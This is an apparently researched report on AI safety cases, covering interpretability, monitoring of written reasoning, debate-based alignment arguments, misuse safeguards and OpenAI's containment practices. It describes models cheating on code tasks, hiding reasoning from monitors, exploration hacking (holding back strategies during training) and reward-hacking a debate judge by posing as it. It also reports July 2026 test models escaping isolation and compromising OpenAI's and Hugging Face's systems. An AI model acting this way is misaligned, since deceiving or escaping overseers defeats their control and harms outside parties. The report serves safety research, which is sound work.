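Coverage is also a problem. The cheating model showed no signal on prompts that didn't involve code, so a scan that used only general conversation would not have flagged it. The researchers don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the part of the model they can read, and they think a bad behaviour that the model has practised enough might bypass that part. The lens can only identify concepts that match a single word or word fragment, it shows little of interest in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and some of its readings make no sense to people.

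Safety training weakened the signal in the cheating model, but it also made the model behave somewhat better. The signal might have weakened because the model became less misaligned, or because training made the remaining misalignment harder to detect. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the signal with the model's behaviour at several points during safety training, and in several models.

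Another experiment used training to change what the lens reads. The researchers taught Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted it and asked for one, then tested it without interruptions. Its average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honest" and "ethical" appeared more often in the lens. When the researchers deleted the directions for these words, the score rose back to 0.22. The experiment is promising evidence for AISI's removal role, since it changed a model's behaviour by changing its internal reasoning. However, a developer who trains a model this way can't treat honest-looking lens readings as independent evidence of honesty.

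### Written reasoning as evidence

People and other AI models can read written reasoning without special tools. To use it in a safety case, a developer could first show that the model can't cause the harm without writing out its reasoning, which is an inability argument about a restricted version of the model. The developer would then need to show that a monitor would notice harmful reasoning in the text. This might work for a model too capable for an ordinary inability argument, since a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate steps.

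The two steps combine into a single miss rate. Suppose the model could carry out 20% of harmful plans without writing anything incriminating, and the monitor misses 5% of the plans that appear in its written reasoning. The overall miss rate is 20% + 80% × 5% = 24%. In this example, a perfect monitor would still miss 20%, so most of the research would have to go into measuring what models can do without writing it down.

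The lens can show things that a model registers internally but leaves out of its text. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. The lens showed words such as "injection" and "fraud", but the model ignored the results without comment and reported invented ones. In another, researchers started Sonnet 4.5's answer with an option it had previously rejected. The lens often showed "BUT" at that point, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. Both tests were artificial, and neither shows a model planning harm.

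Complete reasoning can also mislead. During the Claude break-ins, a monitor looking only for harmful intent might have read Mythos 5's reasoning and seen that the model thought it was doing an exercise.

Monitorability, or how reliably an observer can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. This matters for OpenAI's safety argument, which relies partly on monitors that read the model's reasoning. A developer can't assume that a monitor's miss rate on an earlier model will hold for a new one, and the evidence may be weakest for the most capable model.

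In a reply to Neel Nanda's essay on interpretability, an AI control researcher says the models people most need to control are reasonably likely to reason in "neuralese", an internal form that nobody can read. That researcher's control work therefore assumes that monitoring written reasoning won't be possible. Another reply suggests that the bigger danger is training models against the monitor, which could leave reasoning that is easy to read but no longer reliable. Developers can avoid this second problem by keeping monitors out of training, but if neuralese turned out to work better than readable reasoning, they would have to give up some performance to avoid using it.

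### Can interpretability become reliable enough?

According to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025), Amodei's April 2025 essay sets Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". In the longer term, Amodei wants something like a brain scan that would be very likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that attackers could exploit. He argues that recent work on tracing a model's reasoning steps has made this realistic, and he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years.

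Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agrees that behaviour is poor evidence, but argues that interpretability has equally deep problems. The tools miss things, researchers have no ground truth against which to measure progress, and a capable model might learn to make its computations unreadable. Above all, researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily tell whether there is none or they missed it, and Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough meaning of "highly reliable", and doubts that either interpretability or behaviour tests will reach it for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough.

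Nanda isn't certain of this, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find methods that people haven't. He later added a note that Amodei doesn't go as far as calling interpretability the only reliable path. The two disagree less than the title suggests. Both want more interpretability research and expect it to find real problems. Amodei expects interpretability to become a diagnostic test that developers could eventually rely on, while Nanda expects it to be one imperfect layer among several.

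One reply to Nanda's essay supports him, saying that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they address. Another supports the other side, pointing out that companies put far more effort into making a released model sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. Internals might therefore be much more informative than outputs in real models, in which case experiments with planted flaws would understate the value of interpretability. *AuditBench* trains its models not to confess, which only partly addresses this problem.

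An imperfect scan of a model's internals can still add a lot to behaviour tests if it misses different models. If the tests miss 20% of misaligned models and the scan misses 30%, together they miss 6% if their errors are independent, but 20% if the scan catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway. For example, the agent found the model that opposed AI regulation only by reading its internals, so the scan added something there. For a safety case, researchers should therefore measure how often interpretability catches misaligned models that the best behaviour tests miss, which its average success rate doesn't show.

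Nanda has become more pessimistic since 2025. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what models are thinking. The July 2026 results support a more modest use of interpretability, in which researchers look for particular signals and change them to see what happens.

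No public result meets Amodei's 2027 goal. The best tools in *AuditBench*, which relied on prompting, found the planted behaviour in just over half of runs. Amodei's longer forecast extends to 2035, but he also wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, developers will need safety cases for such systems several years before they have a reliable scan.

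## Arguing from the training method: the case built on debate

Until a reliable scan exists, a developer might argue from how it trained the model. If a training game rewards honesty and the model has learned to play it well, there is some reason to expect honest answers, even where nobody can check them or read the model's internals. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025) sets out such a safety case. It was the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, and the first to use theory about a training technique as its main evidence.

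They wrote the argument as if it worked. They divided the top-level claim into smaller claims until each could rest on a piece of evidence, and then listed the defeaters. Where they had no evidence, they said so, and in two places they left the evidence box in their diagram blank. They turned each gap into a research question. They don't think a developer could make a strong argument this way with current techniques.

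### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (*AI safety via debate*, 2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) gives an example from software. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces through the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one that calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the live system runs, and the judge can check that without reading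 the rest of the code.

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy answers staff questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre, where it spends about 12 hours on a question that would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The safety case depends on four claims:

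1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. That share stays small during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate errors at that rate.

### Has the model learned to play well?

The first claim requires training to have reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy. A developer can see when training levels off, but must also show that the models didn't settle on a worse way of playing. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues have only weak evidence for this. Algorithms can efficiently solve similar games when every strategy fits in a table, but a neural network's strategies don't fit in one.

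Of the obstacles, they worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The developer therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but nobody knows how to get one.

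One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing near its best. However, the opponent is a version of the same model and might hold back too. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and estimate how much reward better exploration would have found. These proposals at least don't require a definition of scheming, because they only measure how much reward the model gives up.

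*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that models trained to hold back can resist later reinforcement learning, although monitors could detect them. The problem is therefore more than hypothetical, but the paper doesn't show how often a model would hold back on its own, or how well it would hide it.

### Does good play imply honesty?

To support the second claim, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues imagine a process, impractical to run, in which debaters set out every possible argument and counterargument and human judges decide every final point. They assume this would produce mostly true answers. A real debate follows one path through that tree of arguments, much as a game of Go follows one sequence of moves but still shows who plays better. The developer must show that the single path gives nearly the same answer as the full tree, and that the full tree gives true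 answers.

The single path can go wrong because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still say that it is, divide the possible smaller factors into ten ranges, and claim of each range that it contains no factor. One of those ten claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without factoring the number, and the security of RSA encryption depends on how hard that is. In the original form of debate, the opponent had to pick out the false claim, so the dishonest debater could avoid being refuted.

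Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to remove this advantage. The prover breaks a question into subclaims, and the estimator gives only a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. It gains only if it gets the direction right, and in proportion to the error. In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will usually pick an empty range, where the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If it hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error falls to about 1 point, so it gains almost nothing.

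They prove two results about the prover's average reward. An honest prover can get at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on almost all questions that it can break down suitably, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument and *ρ* measures how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Against a good enough estimator, any prover gets at most

(share of questions answered correctly)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

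where *η* is an allowance that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A developer could therefore infer the model's accuracy from its reward. If the reward is close to the honest level and *η* is small, the model must be answering almost every question correctly. This works only if the estimator is playing well, which depends on the first claim.

The method is more useful when *ρ* is small, because if each subclaim has at most a probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρe* of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most studies find that a drug works. If two-thirds of them do, *ρ* is 4. For a proof with ten steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 10.

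To show that the model is right on more than 95% of questions, using arguments with five levels and *ρ* = 4, a developer would need *η* to be about 1 in 400,000 under the theorem. The limit on the estimator's computation grows with 1/*η*², which is about 170 billion. The actual computation might be lower, but if each claim had ten subclaims, the full tree would have only 100,000 end points, and spelling out the whole argument would take less computation. The proven saving appears only when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each level. When a question has no suitable breakdown, the prover loses even if it is right, which is safe but doesn't help anyone who needs the answer.

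An earlier version of the paper defined this kind of stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof. A safety case that cited the earlier theorem would have relied on a mistaken proof, so reviewers need to check proofs as carefully as experiments.

No theorem about the single path a debate follows can show that the full tree of subclaims gives true answers. Some truths may be hard to defend step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising. A debater could also use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, and judges who see only the end points wouldn't notice. Judges may also share biases, and while their random mistakes should average out during training, the model would learn to exploit systematic ones.

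### How good are the judges?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on ten little-known topics in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. With several judges and weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

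These results support debate, but single judges still chose the wrong one of two answers about 42% of the time. Whether training could still work despite these mistakes depends on how many of them were systematic.

A developer can't have a person judge every debate, so Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume that an AI model simulates human judges. Carro and colleagues had mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of the difference. In its code and logic tests, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

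### Training on debate

These experiments used debate to help judges but did not train the debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems with known answers so that they could see when the reward stopped matching correctness. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

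Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained comments posing as the judge or a critic. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it.

Training the same model directly on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy. Debate training reached a lower accuracy and seemed to have settled there, since by the later stages neither player was clearly improving against nearby versions of the other. Either training hadn't found the best play, which is a problem for the first claim, or the best play didn't fully reward correct answers, which is a problem for the second. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy levelled off.

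They also had to limit the critic's word count. In early runs without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing long answers, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. They also trained a critic to convince the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. This result counts against a safety case built on debate, which needs the truth to be easier to defend than a falsehood.

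Other training results conflict. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues found higher accuracy in a similar experiment, but also found that a critic fooled the judge with spurious objections. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes the worry that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate. The research in Buhl, Pfau and colleagues' example includes many such questions, so success in mathematics is limited evidence that debate would work there.

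### Does honesty last, and how many errors are safe?

A model that was honest during training may behave differently on new tasks. In an interview with Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving described a DeepMind model called Sparrow that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when answering factual questions. After researchers also trained it to write poetry, it remained careful with factual questions but readily wrote racist poems.

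Buhl, Pfau and colleagues propose to keep training the model throughout deployment. Debates would assess every answer and action, and the developer would update the model regularly using the same rewards. The final paper would go through *n* debates, and staff would use it only if it passed them all. If each debate had a 20% chance of passing a false paper, ten independent debates would pass about 1 in 10 million false papers. If the judges shared a blind spot, ten debates might be no better than one. Repeated debates would also reject more sound papers, since if each wrongly rejected 5% of them, ten would reject about 40%.

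The experiments above don't test this kind of continuous training. The training also can't undo harm done before the next update, so it suits only low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster.

The fourth claim is that the example is such a setting. Here the sketch resembles a control argument, because Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it can. They argue that successful sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, *Z*, in a single run, and that the model's error rate makes that many unlikely. For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions and makes errors in 0.1% of them would take about 10 bad actions on average. Chance errors would almost never add up to sabotage if *Z* were 50, but they would in about 8% of runs if *Z* were 15. Nobody has measured *Z*, and it would be 1 if a single false result could mislead the whole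 company.

An average error rate also doesn't stop a model from concentrating its errors in one run. Over a thousand such runs, a 0.1% rate allows 10,000 bad actions, enough to fill an entire run. Retraining during a run would help only with bad actions that the debates detect. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model.

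Correct answers can also cause harm. The agent could write a paper with no false statements that still misleads readers. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debater can be honest, follow the rules of its task and still disclose information it shouldn't.

### Turning the gaps into a research agenda

AISI's alignment team used the sketch to decide what research to do and fund. Many of the gaps are questions for existing fields, such as complexity theory, learning theory and cognitive science, so specialists can work on them without mastering the rest of the argument. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* explains that the team wanted to fund experts who weren't yet working on alignment, and thought there were already enough problems to occupy ten times as many theorists.

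| Claim | Open question | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays well | Can developers detect or prevent exploration hacking? | Monitors detect simple, deliberately trained cases, but there is no guarantee |
| Good play implies honesty | Can a debate protocol defeat obfuscated arguments? | Corrected proof for stable arguments |
| Good play implies honesty | Do real research questions have stable arguments? | Open |
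| Good play implies honesty | Can debate work despite systematic human error? | Debate helps human judges, with mixed results for AI judges |
| Honesty lasts | How should continuous training work, and what counts as one action? | Open |
| Deployment tolerates errors | How can developers stop a model choosing, among many valid answers, the ones that serve a hidden aim? | Open |

Separate groups can work on these questions, but a safety case needs all the answers together. For example, an exploration guarantee would show that a model pursues its reward fully, but that does little to show the model is safe if the judges reward wrong answers. One reader of the agenda objected that some ideas, especially systematic human error, may be too broad to define first and apply later. The team replied that a protocol could assume people are wrong on some unknown small share of questions, and report uncertainty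 whenever errors on that many questions could change the answer.

In 2026, Irving, Jacob Pfau and others left AISI to found Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments and aims to automate much of the research. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts its guaranteed funding at $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. Its founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several at once.

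### Are formal guarantees necessary?

Some researchers think only mathematical guarantees can justify building very capable systems. Tests cover a limited number of situations, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. For instance, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' limit on the prover's reward applies to every dishonest strategy within the stated computing limits, including those no red team has thought of.

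It is unclear whether such guarantees can scale to frontier models. To prove that a model is safe in the world, researchers would have to define harm mathematically, describe the setting in which the model acts, and prove something about a network with perhaps a trillion parameters. According to Resolution, there are weaker proofs, showing that training converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Its founders would like a proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence, but they expect to settle for much less.

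AISI's team thought that experiments on current models might be too weak by themselves and that full formal verification might be too hard, so it chose a middle course, which it calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a training process will meet its specification, up to a small error rate, given enough data, time and network capacity. For debate, the guarantee is a theorem about the game, so the developer still needs experiments to show that a real model plays as the theorem assumes.

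So far, the theory and the experiments don't match closely enough to do this. None of the experiments above used prover-estimator debate, the version with the proof. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used an ordinary critic with a word limit. The most useful next experiment would train models with prover-estimator debate on problems with known answers, and check whether the prover's reward predicts its accuracy, as the theorem implies.

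Theory can also be useful without proving that a system is safe. Irving told Reed that a negative result could give companies a reason to abandon a training method or slow down. The discovery of obfuscated arguments in 2020 was a similar negative result for the original form of recursive debate.

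## Controlling where, by whom and with what safeguards a model is used

A safety argument holds only within its scope. The safety case sketch based on debate, for example, covers one company's use of a model for its own research. It would no longer apply if the company sold the model to the public, because customers would use it for other tasks and the company couldn't reset their computers as it resets its own datacentre.

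Buhl and colleagues want the scope of a safety case to include a detailed description of the system and its intended deployment, including whether the developer will publish the weights. They also want it to list which changes, such as further fine-tuning or wider access, the case allows for and which require a new case. Finally, it should state other limits, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard withstands jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), or an excluded use such as medical diagnosis. People may still use the system for an excluded purpose, so the developer may also have to explain how it will stop them.

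A reactor's operating conditions are fairly easy to write down and enforce because it stays in one place and does one job. A general-purpose model's are harder because people can ask it to do anything. A request to find flaws in a login page could come from the site's owner or from a thief, in exactly the same words. Someone can also split a forbidden project into harmless-looking questions, or build the model into a product with tools the developer never tested. Whether a use is within scope therefore often depends on who is asking and why, which the developer usually can't observe.

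### Narrowing the scope or improving the evidence

Buhl and colleagues think the developer can deal with this either by narrowing the scope to particular applications or, if risk assessment and safeguards become good enough, by keeping it broad.

Limiting a model to a narrow set of uses makes its safety case easier to argue. If a model only answers questions about a company's tax software, the developer can list and test most of what people will do with it. But the developer has to enforce the limit, which takes the same kinds of filters and monitoring that a broad release needs. Narrow limits also rule out useful work. Excluding all security work, for example, would block people protecting their own systems along with attackers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that ChatGPT Work found 13 security problems on his own website in about 15 minutes and took another hour to deal with them,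 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

A safety case with a broad scope allows more uses of the model, but the developer has to pay for research that may fail. In the meantime, the developer must hold the model back or release it with a weaker safety argument. Buhl and colleagues think that both developers and society benefit from a wider scope wherever safety can be assured. The commercial benefit also gives companies a reason to claim a broader scope than their evidence supports.

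In practice, developers release a model widely with safeguards against misuse and restrict its most dangerous abilities to a small group. A safety case needs separate evidence for each measure.

### How much effort does misuse take?

Companies often report how many harmful requests a model refuses, but this is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get it to do forbidden cyber work. If every rewording of a request had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 30 rewordings would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Real rewordings aren't independent, so the true chance could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the refusal rate alone.

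*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and colleagues published in 2025, uses a measure of effort instead. Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help people do serious harm, and argues that its safeguards keep the risk low. The argument has four steps:

1. A red team tries to get around the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort that takes.
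2. The developer puts this estimate into an uplift model, which calculates how far the extra effort would dissuade people from misuse and how much risk remains.
3. The developer keeps updating the estimate during deployment, so that it can respond quickly to new attacks.
4. The developer combines these results into an argument that the risk is low and will stay low.

The red teaming this needs is not prohibitive. If a red-teamer has the same chance of success in every hour, the team would have to work for about 900 hours in total without succeeding to show with 95% confidence that getting around the safeguards takes at least 300 hours on average. This follows from the same rule of three that applies to clean tests, and 900 hours is less than six months of one person's work. It is harder to show that the team is as skilled and motivated as the attackers.

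The uplift model can be simple. One version multiplies three quantities:

*R* = *N* × *S* × *q*,

where *N* is the number of people who start trying to misuse the assistant in a year, *S* is the share of them who get past the safeguards, and *q* is how much the assistant then raises each person's chance of causing the harm. Suppose *N* is 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 10,000. Without safeguards *S* is 1, and the yearly risk is about 1 in 10.

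Suppose that getting past the safeguards takes everyone exactly 300 hours. If half of the people still trying give up every 50 hours, 1 in 64 lasts long enough, and the risk falls to about 1 in 640. But some people may be much more persistent. If the share still trying after *h* hours is 1/(1 + *h*/50), half still give up within the first 50 hours, but 1 in 7 lasts 300 hours, and the risk is about 1 in 70. Red teaming can't show which curve is right, because it measures how hard the safeguards are to bypass, not how long attackers keep trying.

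Attackers may also succeed early by luck. If they have a constant chance of success per hour and need 300 hours on average, about 19% would succeed before giving up, even if half of those still trying gave up every 50 hours. The risk would then be about 1 in 50. So the developer needs to know how much the red team's times vary, as well as their average. If people can retry without penalty, some will get lucky, so closing an account after a few suspicious requests may reduce risk more than a slightly better filter.

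The developer has to keep updating the estimate because attackers share methods. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, anyone can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes it. Suppose the safeguards cut the risk 50-fold when they work, but published jailbreaks defeat them for 18 days a year, or about 5% of the time. The average reduction is only about 15-fold, and most of the remaining risk comes from those 18 days. In this example, fixing jailbreaks twice as fast would reduce the risk more than making the safeguards twice as strong would.

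This kind of safety case gives a decision-maker a number to compare with a limit, which a refusal rate doesn't. Its weakest inputs are *N* and *q*. Nobody has a good count of would-be attackers, and estimates of *q* depend on uplift studies with wide margins of error, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Developers could check another input, the effort estimate, by asking people outside the company who find jailbreaks how long it took and comparing their answers with the red team's figure. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues present their method as one way to justify a claim of low misuse risk.

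### Limiting who gets the dangerous abilities

The other option is to reduce *N*. OpenAI does this with the cyber abilities that put GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level. It runs the public version behind classifiers and gives only a limited group the most advanced abilities. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI had already started releasing some cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders earlier in 2026, before Astra.

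日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the fullest press account of these arrangements. It describes two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, which give access to stronger model abilities only to experts and researchers who have passed a review. OpenAI counts both among its protections against attackers.

A model with two groups of users has two scopes. For the public version, the developer has to argue that the safeguards hold, as in the misuse case. For the restricted version, it has to argue that its checks keep attackers out and that accounts stay with the people it approved. If it approves 5,000 accounts, and in a given year 1 in 1,000 belongs to an impostor or falls into the wrong hands, about five accounts would reach the wrong people, and the chance that none would is under 1%. The restriction cuts *N* from anyone with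 an account to about five, but those five face fewer safeguards, so *S* and *q* are higher.

A developer could measure its error rate by paying a red team to apply under false identities and to try to take over approved accounts. Monitoring would provide a second check. 日本時事新聞 reports that after release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in cyber attacks, biological misuse or illicit copying of the model. They can combine information from several accounts, which helps them detect a project that someone has split into small pieces. These investigations happen after the fact, so they work best against harms that take many steps over a long time.

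Access limits also become less useful as other models catch up. Within months of OpenAI's first restricted releases, other companies had released open-weight models whose cyber capabilities OpenAI described as only a few months behind the frontier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage.

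A safety case that relies on limited access therefore needs an expiry date. Before that date, the developer can argue that the limit prevents attacks. Afterwards, it can argue only that its model adds little to what attackers can already do, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that such comparisons can hide a steady rise in risk. The benefit of the delay also depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws that a restricted model finds, so the developer would need evidence of how long fixes take. If they take a year, a lead of a few months prevents only some of the attacks.

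Restricting access can also hinder defenders. OpenAI believes broader access to capable models could favour them by making flaws faster and easier to find and fix. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers needs to be tested empirically, and the answer may differ between a company with a large security team and a hospital running old software.

### A test that became a deployment

The developer's own staff are also users, and their work can go outside its scope. In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to test the models' full abilities. OpenAI said the models got past controls intended to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, most of the activity came from an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol,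 that OpenAI did not plan to release.

The false assumption was that the models could affect only the test environment. If that had been true, reducing the safeguards would have put nobody outside it at risk. Because it was false, the test also involved Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

The developer's written rules also didn't cover this model during the July tests. A safety case for release would not have applied, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. The company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, but Astra became the first model at that level only in September. OpenAI did have controls in place, but the framework didn't require it to argue, before the tests, that they were strong enough for these models.

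A developer tests a model to find out how capable it is, but has to know how capable it is to decide how much containment the test needs. Good elicitation makes this problem worse because testers remove refusals and other safeguards, so containment has to make up for their absence. One solution is to assume the highest plausible capability, contain the model accordingly, and relax the controls only when the results justify it. This takes time and money, and some tests may be impossible to run that way.

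OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

### OpenAI's practices for training runs

OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In August, it also kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they met its new security standard, and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

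The company extended monitoring to all training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

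On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about training. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that ideally this would amount to a safety case, its "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express, the guidelines have three parts:

- Alignment training. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should check training data with both AI agents and people. They should set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, beyond which training stops. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.
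- Containment. Developers should repeatedly attack their own training environments, using versions of the model from the current run, and fix the gaps they find. They should test every service the model could reach.
- Monitoring. A live system should catch as much misaligned behaviour as possible, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. Records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can alter.

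These practices are sensible, and several address assumptions that failed in July. But a developer could follow all of them and still not know how likely a harmful escape is. To turn the list into a safety case, the developer would need numbers such as the share of planted violations the monitor catches, the time from violation to pause, and the number of attack attempts the containment has survived.

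A second incident, on 20 September, provided some of these numbers. An agent in a training run got limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The decision to stop was the slow step, and a safety case that assumed a pause within an hour of detection would have underestimated the delay by a factor of more than two.

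OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The instruction takes effect where the model runs, so it works even if researchers haven't built a way to stop into their own programs. Control Room doesn't shorten the time people take to decide, so if it had existed in September, the stop would still have taken most of the two and a half hours, unless the system had acted without waiting for a person.

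### The evidence OpenAI requires at each stage

OpenAI's document of 18 November covers everything from training to public release, whereas the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires the model to pass a safety review before moving from one to the next. The table summarises 日本時事新聞's description.

| Stage | Use | Main protections | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
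|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring | Continuing red-team attacks on the isolation |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and monitorability, including replays of past coding work |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations at large | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Further safety tests, automated attacks on safeguards, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside tests of the most capable models |

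This is a reasonable way to control scope, because the argument changes with the setting. During research, OpenAI has to show that its containment works, without relying on alignment. Once employees use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the company's own systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and it makes the case depend more on how the model behaves. After public release, the company also has to deal with users who want the model to do harm.

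Research can also be the riskiest use. The models haven't finished the safety training and reviews that a release requires, and a training run produces many actions that nobody checks individually. Researchers may also run far more agents together than customers do, and a test of one agent wouldn't cover such a large group. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics.

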